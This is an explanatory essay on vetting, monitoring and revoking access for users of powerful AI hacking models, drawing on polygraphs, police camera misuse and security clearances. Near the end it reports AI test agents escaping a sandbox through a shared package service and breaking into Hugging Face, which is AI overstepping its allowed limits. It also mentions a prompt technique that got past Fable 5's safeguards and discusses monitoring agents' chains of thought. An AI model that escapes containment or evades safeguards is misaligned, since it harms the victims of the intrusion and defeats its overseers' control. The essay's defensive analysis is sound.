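|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The top row resembles a criminal investigation, in which detectives test only people they already suspect. A polygraph can help in such an investigation but is nearly useless for screening a whole workforce.

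In the agency with 10 spies, a second check would reduce the number of loyal employees under suspicion from about 1,600 to 256, and the expected number of spies caught from 8 to 6.4, because a spy who passes either check is cleared. These figures assume the two checks are independent, but someone who fails one polygraph because of nerves may well fail the next for the same reason. Doctors solve this problem by following a cheap test with a better one of a different kind, such as a biopsy. The National Research Council found no such test to follow the polygraph.

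The bottom row matches the planning figure suggested earlier, that one in 10,000 AI users turns harmful each year. But that figure describes members, and applicants may be riskier, since criminals who want the tool will apply for it. If 1% of applicants were infiltrators, about one in 21 flagged applicants would be an infiltrator. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an estimate of the share of applicants who are infiltrators. If that share is well above the rate among members, the same imperfect check does more good at admission than in routine screening later.

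Passing a check also proves less than people tend to think. At the lenient setting, the share of spies falls by only about a fifth, from 10 in 10,000 among all employees to 8 in 9,959 among those who pass. Yet the committee found that many security officials believed passing a polygraph clears a person of suspicion. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, could probably have taken three such tests during 15 years of spying and still done considerable damage before anyone caught him.

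The committee did think polygraphs could deter some spies and prompt others to confess, but this depends on people believing that the machine works. Entry checks for AI access may deter people in the same way. For example, a criminal who is willing to fill in a web form may give up if asked for a passport.

### Psychological screening

The critical-path theory of insider betrayal begins with a personal vulnerability, so a test of character might seem more promising than a test of truthfulness. The US Defense Department asked its research centre PERSEREC whether screening most or all of its applicants, including military recruits, civilians and contractors, could prevent insider attacks. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) drew on published research and interviews with nine specialists in psychological assessment, and concluded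 that large-scale screening would be premature.

They found good evidence that personality is related to the risk of an attack. People who are manipulative, entitled or quick to anger seem to pose more risk. But much of the evidence again comes only from known attackers, and it doesn't show how much of a trait should cause concern. Some of the relevant traits, such as narcissism and introversion, are also common.

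Suppose one applicant in 10,000 overall would turn harmful in a year, and one in ten has a trait that triples the risk compared with applicants who lack it. Applicants with the trait would then have a risk of one in 4,000. In a pool of 10,000, refusing all 1,000 applicants with the trait would prevent an average of one harmful case every four years. A trait can therefore be a real risk factor but a poor reason to refuse anyone.

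Applicants also lie. Baweja and colleagues cite research finding that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distorted their answers to look better, and an infiltrator has more reason to do so than most. Some questionnaires include questions designed to expose implausible answers. Another method relies on a clinician's judgement instead of the applicant's own account, but the interview and scoring take at least three hours per person, so screening 10,000 applicants would occupy about 18 clinicians full-time for a year.

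All nine specialists nevertheless favoured screening more people than the department does now, though not everyone. Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the most sensitive jobs and reassessing employees when colleagues or supervisors report a concern, because people change after they are hired. An AI developer could hardly do this for tens of thousands of users, most of whom work for other employers, but it might be reasonable for the few dozen people with access to its most dangerous model.

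### How governments screen people who handle pathogens and nuclear material

Laboratory workers who handle dangerous pathogens face a simpler check. Since 2003, the FBI has screened everyone in the United States who seeks access to "select agents", a federal list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and Ebola. It takes fingerprints and searches government databases for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or an involuntary commitment to a mental institution. The FBI has screened tens of thousands of people and refused well under 1% of them.

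That low refusal rate doesn't show whether the screening works. Laboratories mostly put forward people they have already chosen to employ, and people who know that a conviction will disqualify them may not apply. Nobody knows what the refused applicants would have done. The FBI avoids part of the polygraph's problem by looking for recorded facts, which it can verify and the applicant can dispute, but these facts may have little to do with the danger an applicant poses.

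The FBI's check also misses anything that isn't recorded in a database. Bruce Ivins continued to work with anthrax for several years after the screening began, because the poisoning plan he had described to a counsellor had not led to a conviction. Since 2012, the government has also required laboratories to assess each worker's suitability before granting access to the most dangerous agents, and to keep watching for problems afterwards.

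The Department of Energy goes further with people who handle or guard nuclear material. Baweja and colleagues describe the process at one site, which includes an interview, cognitive tests, a mental health questionnaire and a mental state examination, with a new psychological examination every year. The government can do this because the workforce is small and the employees can't easily refuse.

AI developers don't have the FBI's databases or an employer's authority over most of their users, but they can copy the principle that people should face more checks as the material becomes more dangerous.

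### What each check on AI users can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their entry terms several times in 2026. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

| Check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity verification for individuals, who must be at least 18; business verification by an outside company, Persona, for organisations | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number |
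| Employer | Red is for organisations only; an administrator must submit an organisation's application | The top two tiers are for organisations only, which must attest that they run background checks |
| Purpose | Applicants may have to describe their work; access is for internal use | Applicants describe their work; serving clients requires separate approval |
| Authority over targets | Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test | In-house and government testing teams confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance |
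| Login | Individuals need a physical security key; Red organisations need a company-controlled login | Defense Access requires multi-factor login, and from 15 December a form that resists phishing; higher tiers already require that form |

Identity documents mainly help against impostors. They also let a developer link a new application to an earlier refusal or ban. They do little about an infiltrator who applies under a real name, and nothing about drift or leaks. All three BlackCat attackers could presumably have shown genuine passports. Business registration has a similar weakness, since criminals have set up companies to buy the attack tool Brute Ratel. Anthropic slows this down by requiring small testing firms without recognised credentials to have been registered for at least a year, but a criminal can wait or buy an older company.

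An employer or sponsor offers some protection against infiltration, because it has usually known the applicant longer than the developer has. It may also notice later changes in behaviour that could indicate drift. But the developer has to trust the employer's judgement. DigitalMint said it ran background checks, and it still hired Angelo Martino. Admitting people through their employer can also increase the risk of a leak, because it gives access to people the developer hasn't examined itself.

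Applicants can easily lie about their purpose, and a criminal can describe a penetration test as convincingly as an honest tester can, perhaps by copying a real tester's website. Anthropic therefore asks firms that want Red Team Access for evidence it can check independently, such as public credit for finding a flaw or an industry accreditation. This keeps out infiltrators who can't produce such a record, but skilled people can also be dishonest. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits, had an excellent record. The statement of purpose is more useful after admission, when a developer can compare it with what the member does and perhaps notice if the two start to differ.

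Proof of authority to test the target is the most direct evidence that an act is a test rather than an attack. A developer that verified this authority before every test could obstruct both an infiltrator and a drifting employee. Developers now largely rely on the applicant's word. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that each test has approval, but doesn't list this confirmation among the credentials a testing firm must provide. A developer could instead issue a code and ask the target's owner to place it on the website under test, much as companies already do to prove that they control a web address.

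That method doesn't suit a researcher who studies a copy of a program on a private computer, and it can't stop somebody from taking an exploit developed in an authorised test and using it elsewhere. Genuine permission can also be disputed, as it was for the two testers jailed in Iowa.

Secure login protects against outsiders who steal an honest member's password. For individuals, OpenAI doesn't accept digital keys that synchronise between devices, because it wants to tie access to an object that nobody can copy. It also normally accepts API requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses. These measures reduce impersonation and accidental leaks, but they don't stop infiltrators or members who turn harmful after joining, since both have valid keys. They also don't stop a member from deliberately letting a friend use the account.

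Secure login has a great advantage over the other checks because it requires no judgement of character. An honest applicant can nearly always satisfy it by buying the right security key. However, a member who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account.

OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards. This is sensible because none of the five checks can reliably identify someone who will become harmful after joining.

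### Wrongful refusals, privacy and small firms

A wrongful refusal harms the applicant and anyone the applicant would have protected. The National Research Council reports that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, and morale suffered badly.

AI developers can make similar mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members, apologised, and told them to apply again. It has not said whether the fault let in anyone OpenAI should have refused. OpenAI also tells users that its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

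Supporters of strict vetting can reply that losing access to a special model is much less serious than losing a career. Refused applicants keep the public models, and Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers the rest of their application. This reply is good for most everyday defensive work, but weak for professional testers whose work the public models refuse to do.

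Easy reapplication also helps infiltrators. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of stopping an infiltrator, someone who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting in, and could make all five attempts within about a month. Reviewers can prevent much of this by reading new applications alongside old ones. They can also follow the committee's advice on polygraphs, treating a failed test as a reason to investigate further but never as sufficient grounds to act against someone. For an AI developer, that usually means asking for another piece of evidence before refusing an application.

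The privacy objection to vetting is that it creates a file of applicants' passports, employers and security work. That file would be valuable to a spy because it identifies people with access to powerful hacking tools. Some researchers also have good reason to stay out of it. For example, someone who investigates government spyware may not want to give their passport to a company that works with a government to review applicants.

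Developers could answer part of this privacy objection by collecting less data. They could keep the result of an identity check but delete the image, and leave background checks to employers, as Anthropic does. The developer then learns only that a background check took place, which protects the employee's privacy but leaves the developer unable to judge how thorough the check was. Psychological tests are the hardest to defend on privacy grounds because they reveal a great deal about a person but do little to predict whether they will cause harm. Baweja and colleagues also warn that such screening may discourage people from seeking treatment.

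Large firms find vetting easier because they already have the paperwork. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can support its case with the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a recognised security certificate, or a programme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders to report flaws. Freelancers can't apply for Anthropic's tier. OpenAI still accepted individuals for Red in August but now reserves it for organisations, with some exceptions. The freelance researcher in Nairobi imagined earlier therefore has no ordinary route to either company's main tier for attack tests.

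The companies reply that small firms have a way to qualify for access, and that many small defenders don't need direct access. A testing firm without the usual credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publicly describes its services, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model themselves, and much lower when they receive only a particular result, such as a repair or a security alert. It has therefore built Mythos 5 into a product that scans customers' own code. That helps a small software company, but not a freelancer who tests other people's systems.

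Risk also grows with the number of users, which weakens the case for preferring organisations. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation in Red Team Access. At the planning rate, a full team has about a 0.75% chance a year of including an offender, compared with 0.01% for a freelancer. A freelancer has no colleagues to notice misconduct, but could partly make up for this by finding a sponsor, preferably a past client or the maintainer of a program in which the freelancer has found flaws. A friend would be a worse choice, because friends sometimes recruit each other into crime.

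### A design that asks for more as the danger grows

The design below builds on the two companies' tiers. It lets individuals run authorised attack tests, verifies that the target has consented, and reserves the most intrusive checks for the few people with the most dangerous access.

| Level | What it allows | What an applicant must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | A filtered model, or a product that returns only repairs and alerts | An ordinary account | Nobody |
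| 2. Defence | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious software | Photo ID matched to a live picture, a physical security key and a description of the work | Mostly software, with a person reviewing every refusal |
| 3. Authorised attack | Break-in tests with the owner's permission | Everything in level 2, plus a client or maintainer who confirms past work, a list of named users, and proof of consent from each target's owner | A trained reviewer |
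| 4. Critical systems | Tests of power grids and similar systems, or use of a model far beyond what attackers have | Everything in level 3, plus an interview, a government background check renewed every three years, and a second person's approval of each test | The developer and a public authority |

A new model would start at the level its hacking skill warrants. OpenAI already does something like this by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, even from organisations it has admitted to Red. When open-weight models catch up, the developer should move its model down a level, since strict vetting can't keep criminals from a capability they can download.

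To see how level 3 might work, suppose that 2,000 firms apply and 20 of them are fronts for criminals. A reviewer first compares each application with business registers and public records of past work. This comparison flags 80% of the fronts and 16% of the genuine firms, the same error rates as the strict polygraph. The reviewer can then call one of the firm's past clients, using a phone number found independently. Suppose that 90% of the fronts and 5% of the genuine firms fail this second check, and that the two checks are independent.

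| Policy | Client calls | Fronts admitted | Genuine firms refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every firm that the records flag | 0 | 4 | 317 |
| Call clients of flagged firms, and refuse those that fail | 333 | About 6 | 16 |
| Skip the records, call clients of every firm, and refuse those that fail | 2,000 | 2 | 99 |

Calling only the flagged firms' clients seems the best policy for level 3. Compared with relying on the records alone, it would wrongly refuse about 300 fewer genuine firms but admit roughly two more fronts. Nearly half of the firms it refused would be fronts, rather than one in 21. At level 4, the developer should call every applicant's clients, because there are fewer applicants and each infiltrator could do much more damage. A genuine firm that fails the check could offer another client, which would reduce wrongful refusals.

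The error rates in this example are invented, but a developer could measure its own. It could send its reviewers false applications and count how many they approve, much as it could test its monitoring with simulated misuse. It could also re-examine a random sample of refused applicants to estimate how many were honest. If it published both results, outsiders would learn much more than they do from the total number of approved members.

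Even perfect screening at entry would not stop users from turning harmful later, so some of the two offenders a year estimated earlier for a scheme with 20,000 users would remain. Peter Williams would probably have passed every background check in level 4 when he joined the company that became part of Trenchant. The requirement most likely to have hindered him is a second person's approval, provided that person did not report to him.

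## How to detect misuse and withdraw access

Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits for 30 months before the company learned of the leak. Vetting can't shorten a delay like that, because it happens before there is any misuse to find. Once someone has access, the damage depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the misuse and acts on it, and partly on what nobody can take back.

### What a developer can take back

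An AI company that hosts a model can close a user's account within minutes. Requests from that account then fail, including those from anyone who stole or rented the login. Most of what the user obtained before then is much harder to recover.

| What the offender has | Can anyone withdraw it? | What others can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| An account on a hosted model | Yes, the developer can | Warn other developers |
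| Malicious code stored with a hosting company | The host can delete it, but not the copies | Warn likely victims |
| An exploit | No | Repair the flaw and persuade people to update |
| Knowledge of a client's defences | No | Change the defences |
| Downloaded model files | No | Withhold later versions |

OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts involved in a malware operation it calls ScopeCreep and worked with the firm hosting the malicious code to take it down. These steps could not help anyone whose computer the attackers had already infected.

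A simple model separates the damage that a cut-off prevents from the damage it doesn't. If an offender does harm h per day and loses access after T days, then

total harm = hT + K

where K is the harm that remains whatever happens to the account. Suppose a vetted tester starts extorting small businesses, at a cost to them of $200,000 a day. On the first day he also sells an exploit that eventually costs other victims $5 million.

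| Detection | Days until cut-off | Harm that depends on time | Irreversible harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | $0.4 million | $5 million | $5.4 million |
| Slow | 600 | $120 million | $5 million | $125 million |

The slow case is plausible, since Angelo Martino had about two years between betraying his first client and the FBI's visit to his home. Quick detection prevents 96% of the harm in this example. But reacting in two hours instead of two days would save less than $400,000, because almost all the remaining harm is irreversible. A developer that already reacts within days should therefore put more effort into blocking the most dangerous outputs than into reacting faster.

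The model understates the harm from slow detection, because irreversible harm usually grows with time too. If the tester sold a similar exploit every month, he would sell 20 in 600 days, and the total would be $220 million.

The delay T also includes the time between suspicion and action. Trenchant suspected a leak for about ten months before Williams confessed. Closing a hosted model's account takes almost no time, so nearly all of T is the time people take to notice misuse and decide to act.

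### Police searches and the logs nobody read

Licence-plate cameras provide some of the best recent evidence on how quickly organisations notice misuse, because every search leaves a record. The American company Flock has more than 120,000 roadside cameras. A police officer with a login can search for a plate number without a warrant and see where the cameras have recorded that car.

Authorities have accused at least 50 officers of misusing license plate readers, or charged them with it, according to a Washington Post investigation republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had tracked wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. Forty-six of the 50 cases involved Flock's system.

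The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted her that he had used a Flock camera, implying he had done it only once. She found out about the rest from Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs obtained through public-records requests. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

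| Police force | Searches | Period | How the searches came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | 13 months | The chief told the woman, who later checked public logs |
| Joplin, Missouri | 542 | 10 months | A campaign group studied public logs |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 179 | 2 months | A woman checked public logs |
| Mooresville, North Carolina | 31 | Not given | The department audited its own logs |

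The Joplin case comes from The Drive, the Milwaukee case from IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and the Mooresville case from Shapiro's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (2026). Four cases can't show how well audits work in general, but the one an employer found had by far the fewest searches.

The other three forces had all the evidence they needed in their own logs. A rule that flagged any plate an officer searched ten times in a month without a case number would have caught the Georgia chief within about two weeks, even if he had divided his searches evenly between the two women. Detectives following a real suspect would also trigger the rule, but they could give a case number. An officer who knew the rule could stay below the limit, but he would have to track his victims less often.

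Officers usually gave a reason for each search, but the reasons were of little use. The Milwaukee officer entered "investigation" all 179 times. In Joplin, campaigners found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case.

In April 2026 Flock introduced a feature that scans searches for suspicious patterns and alerts supervisors, and about one agency in four has turned it on. In Albany, Georgia, the police department fired five officers after the feature flagged possible misconduct. Albany may have had an unusually serious problem, but five dismissals in one city suggest that many cases are missing from the national count of 50. An investor in Flock called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". They amount to about one in 3,000 of the system's 140,000 active users, but they include only officers who were caught, and most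 agencies had not turned on the feature.

An alert to supervisors would not have helped in Braselton, where the offender was the chief. Prosecutors in Milwaukee have charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct that included misusing Flock. He had been investigating a colleague's misuse of the same system. Williams likewise oversaw the search for Trenchant's leak. Alerts should therefore go to somebody outside the suspect's chain of command. Flock's chief executive has said he doesn't think it is his company's job to "police the police", but an AI developer is well placed to receive these alerts because it can read a member organisation's logs without asking the organisation's managers.

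AI developers have no equivalent of Have I Been Flocked, which exposed misuse that employers had missed. They could let the verified owner of a network ask whether any member had used a model against that network. The answer might reveal a confidential test that the owner's security team had commissioned, so the developer would have to investigate privately before replying.

### Watching people instead of their searches

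The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances at fixed intervals, every five years for top-secret clearances and every ten for secret ones, according to the Department of War. Under continuous vetting, computers check official records all the time and alert a security officer when something new appears. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) explains that the government ended these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. By then it had enrolled 78% of the people it eventually wants to cover in continuous vetting.

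The Defense Department estimates that worrying information now surfaces about three years sooner for people with top-secret clearances and seven years sooner for those with secret ones, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*, an article on a job site for cleared workers. These estimates look too high. If problems arise at random times, the average wait until the next check is two and a half years when checks happen every five years, and five years when they happen every ten. The old reinvestigations may often have run late, or the department may have counted the delay differently. Worrying information probably still surfaces years sooner than it used to.

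The drawback of continuous vetting is the number of alerts. It produced about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on for every 100 people enrolled in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, from the same site. ExecutiveGov reports that 948,000 contractors make up about a quarter of those enrolled, which implies roughly 3.8 million people and 43,000 alerts a quarter. Known cases of cleared people who began spying averaged 1.4 a year. Most alerts must therefore concern lesser problems. Many of these are worth knowing about, but a reviewer looking for spies would hardly ever find one.

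Reviewers are also falling behind. Alerts awaiting investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Unresolved alerts have kept some contractors from moving to new jobs. In terms of the model, the government has shortened the time until suspicion but may have lengthened the time until a decision. The council rates progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

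Record checks also don't detect the misuse itself. They might reveal an arrest or a new debt, but few of the people convicted of stealing defence material had visible money troubles. An AI developer has better evidence in its own logs, and it would need a very good reason to monitor the finances of thousands of people it doesn't employ.

### Limits that work before anyone notices

A developer can also reduce the harm from offenders it hasn't yet detected.

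One way to withdraw access is to let it expire. Suppose each grant lasts 90 days and the developer renews it only after a fresh check. An offender who starts at a random point in the period would keep access for 45 days on average. In the extortion example, total harm would then average $14 million instead of $125 million. This assumes the check catches the offender. Confirming only that the member still works at the same firm would not, though it would remove people who have changed jobs, whose forgotten accounts are a common source of leaks. Expiry limits the harm when monitoring is poor, but a lot can happen between checks, which is why the government abandoned its five-year and ten-year checks.

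Limits on volume and targets reduce the harm an account can do each day. An honest tester usually works for a few clients at a time, so a developer could restrict each account to a short list of approved networks and require a new approval to add one. An example OpenAI published in May shows why this matters at the most permissive level of access. When asked to run an exploit against a live web address, the version of GPT-5.5 for ordinary vetted defenders declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test system and returned details of it. Nothing in the request could have established whether the address belonged to the user. OpenAI's controls for that level include "approved-use scoping", or limits on what each member may use the model for.

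Research on a private copy of a program involves no network to list, so a limit on volume may be more useful. A member who suddenly asks for 50 working exploits in a week, after months of asking for two, should get a phone call before receiving any more. The limit will sometimes interrupt an honest team during an emergency.

Requiring a second person's approval is the strongest of these limits, because a lone offender then has to deceive or recruit somebody, but it is also the slowest. Civil-liberties lawyers want officers to get a judge's warrant before searching Flock's records, and a former police commander replies that most such searches are urgent. People responding to a network break-in at 3 a.m. can make the same objection. A sensible compromise would let them proceed alone in an emergency and have someone review the session the next day. Ideally the approver should work elsewhere,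 since the three BlackCat attackers could have approved one another's requests.

Logs support all of these limits if users can't edit them and somebody reads them. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a recent alert. An investigator who first heard of a case like Williams's after 30 months would need much older records, so the developer should keep, for several years, at least a summary of what each vetted member did.

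### Whether removal lasts

Closing an account ends one person's access to one company's models. The person may then switch to another company's models, as some police officers join another department after being fired.

*The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) traced all 98,000 full-time officers who worked for almost 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, just under 1,100 working officers, or 3% of the total, had previously been fired. These officers were more likely to lose their next job than new recruits or experienced officers who had never been fired, and more likely to face a complaint for a "moral character violation". Linderman (2020), in *Study*, reports that they tended to get fired about twice as often as others. The data don't show the precise reasons for the firings, and some later firings may have happened because new employers watched these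 officers more closely.

Officers fired from their most recent job had trouble finding work, and those who found it took a long time and tended to end up in smaller agencies with less money. Similarly, a banned AI user might move to a developer with weaker monitoring, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The ban would still help, because the best open models lag several months behind in hacking skill.

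Grunwald and Rappaport describe two cases that show the value and limits of shared records. The officer who shot twelve-year-old Tamir Rice in Cleveland had left an earlier police job after supervisors judged that he could not make good decisions under stress. Cleveland hired him without reviewing his file. In Texas, a drug task force hired Tom Coleman despite finding discipline problems and other warning signs in his background check. His uncorroborated testimony helped convict most of the roughly 50 people arrested in one town, and the governor later pardoned the defendants. A shared list might have stopped Cleveland from hiring the officer, but the Texas task force already had the information and ignored it, much as some financial firms hire advisers with public misconduct records.

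AI developers share some information about attackers. After a tip from an industry partner, OpenAI found a group of accounts whose behaviour was typical of North Korean hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced a shared list of banned users, so someone banned by one for misuse could apply to the other with a clean record.

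A useful list should contain only people whose identity a company has verified and whose serious misuse it has confirmed. It should include the evidence so that the next company can judge for itself. Whoever runs the list should tell people that they are on it and remove them after some years. Without these safeguards, one developer's mistake could shut an honest researcher out of the whole industry.

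### Wrongful bans and appeals

Mistakes of this kind seem to happen, though outsiders can rarely confirm them. In June 2026 OpenAI deactivated an account for "Cyber Abuse", though its owners say they were only testing their own app and servers for flaws. Their forum post, *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, says OpenAI had already given their appeal a final rejection. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter of security specialists attributes a ban to pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT, presumably because the résumés were full of hacking terms. The recruiter received what looked like a form letter ruling out any further appeal and suspects that no human had read the case.

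Both accounts are one-sided, and a criminal would tell much the same story. But they are plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged in February that restrictions on hacking had created friction for people acting in good faith. Under its stated rules, certain violations lead to a warning before deactivation, and users can appeal.

Anthropic's stated reasons for banning users include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says banned users can fill in an appeal form, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can request a review. Warnings to businesses that connect their software directly to its models depend on violations across the whole account, so one employee's violations could affect colleagues who followed the rules.

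Anthropic also publishes figures on appeals, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, cites the earlier figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Success rate of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

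The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%, while the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or it became more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, which is roughly the minimum error rate. If the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the rate would be nearly 11%, but people with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal. These figures cover bans for every reason, so we can't infer much from them about security researchers in particular. But they show how much damage a shared list could do if companies automatically added every ban to it.

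Appeals can also reinstate the wrong people. The Meridian Star's *Fired and rehired* describes hundreds of American police officers who returned to their jobs after being fired for misconduct. In the cases where details were available, about half the total, departments had fired 88 officers for dishonesty. San Antonio's police chief had to reinstate the same officer twice. An appeal should therefore examine whether the misuse happened, not only whether the company followed its procedure.

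A temporary suspension avoids much of this conflict. Suppose an alert has a chance q of being right, an offender does harm h per day, and an honest user loses c for each day without access. Suspending the account during the investigation is worthwhile if

qh > (1 − q)c

If h is $200,000, as in the earlier example, and c is $1,000, suspension is worthwhile whenever q is above about 0.5%. The developer should then act on an alert even if 199 out of 200 such alerts are false. But if the user is a hospital's security team fighting off an attack, a day without the model might cost $100,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. The developer should phone that team before cutting it off.

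The calculation justifies a pause of a day or two, with a human review at the end, but not a permanent ban on the same evidence, because an honest user's losses would then continue indefinitely. Under a fair procedure, the provider would tell the user what triggered the suspension, at least in general terms, set a deadline for the review, and give the appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic warns users that its responses to appeals are currently slower than usual, and for a suspended defender the delay may matter as much as the outcome.

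### The withdrawal of June 2026

The broadest withdrawal of access so far did not target any particular offender. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

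The US government acted quickly when it learned of this. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone that day.

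The vetted partners, including parts of the NSA, therefore lost Mythos 5 because of a weakness in the public model's safeguards. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an official's account, relayed by a journalist, that the agency's red teams had lost the model because their access came through Glasswing. These teams attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. Another source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

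More than 40 security leaders soon signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, and the number later passed 100. They argued that the order took the best models from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports. Anthropic's tests support the second point, since every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the signatories named several rival models that they said could do the same. The government's side is harder to assess because it did not publish the order, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern.

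Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic announced this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

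Nobody has published a count of the repairs the withdrawal delayed or the attacks it let through. The direct damage was probably modest, because the models had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order six months later, after hospitals and power companies had built their daily work around a model, could do much more harm. Defenders who depend on a hosted model would be wise to keep a backup ready, perhaps an open-weight model.

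The settlement also had a lasting drawback. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic now requires photo ID from vetted users, which might let it apply another such order more narrowly, but it would still have to cut off the foreign defenders.

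## Whether AI systems make safer defenders than people

The order of June 2026 treated AI models as tools that people might misuse. A model can also do defensive work itself, choosing its own steps for hours at a time, so its operator must decide whether to trust the model as well as its users.

### The case for AI defenders

PERSEREC's researchers studied 83 people who had removed defence material, and money was a motive for 40 of them. A model gains nothing by selling a client's secrets, and it can't become bitter about losing a promotion. If it has no use for money and no career to protect, the most common reasons trusted people turn harmful don't apply to it.

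An AI agent is also easier to watch than a person. Angelo Martino betrayed his clients in a chat window that his employer couldn't see. A company that runs an AI agent can record every command the agent issues and every reply it gets. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The company can search it for signs of trouble, and no employer has a comparable record for its staff.

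The greatest advantage of AI systems may be that they can be tested more thoroughly than people. A developer can put a model through the same temptation 1,000 times before giving it access to anything real, which nobody can do with a job applicant. A scheme with 5,000 human members would need 60 years without an incident to show that fewer than one in 100,000 turn harmful each year. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could complete 300,000 test sessions in days or weeks. If none went wrong, the same arithmetic would put the failure rate below about one in 100,000 sessions.

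AI defenders are also fast, and they may need to be. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents took about 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed. A human team can't sort through that much activity unaided during an attack.

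Finally, a developer that fixes a fault in a model can apply the fix to every copy it runs, while retraining a police officer improves only that officer.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the argument about speed. It is also the best available check on the other arguments, because the agents that carried it out had no greed or grievance, were monitored by their developer, and were in the middle of a test.

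### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents, but the agents shared one internal service that supplied software packages.

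The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

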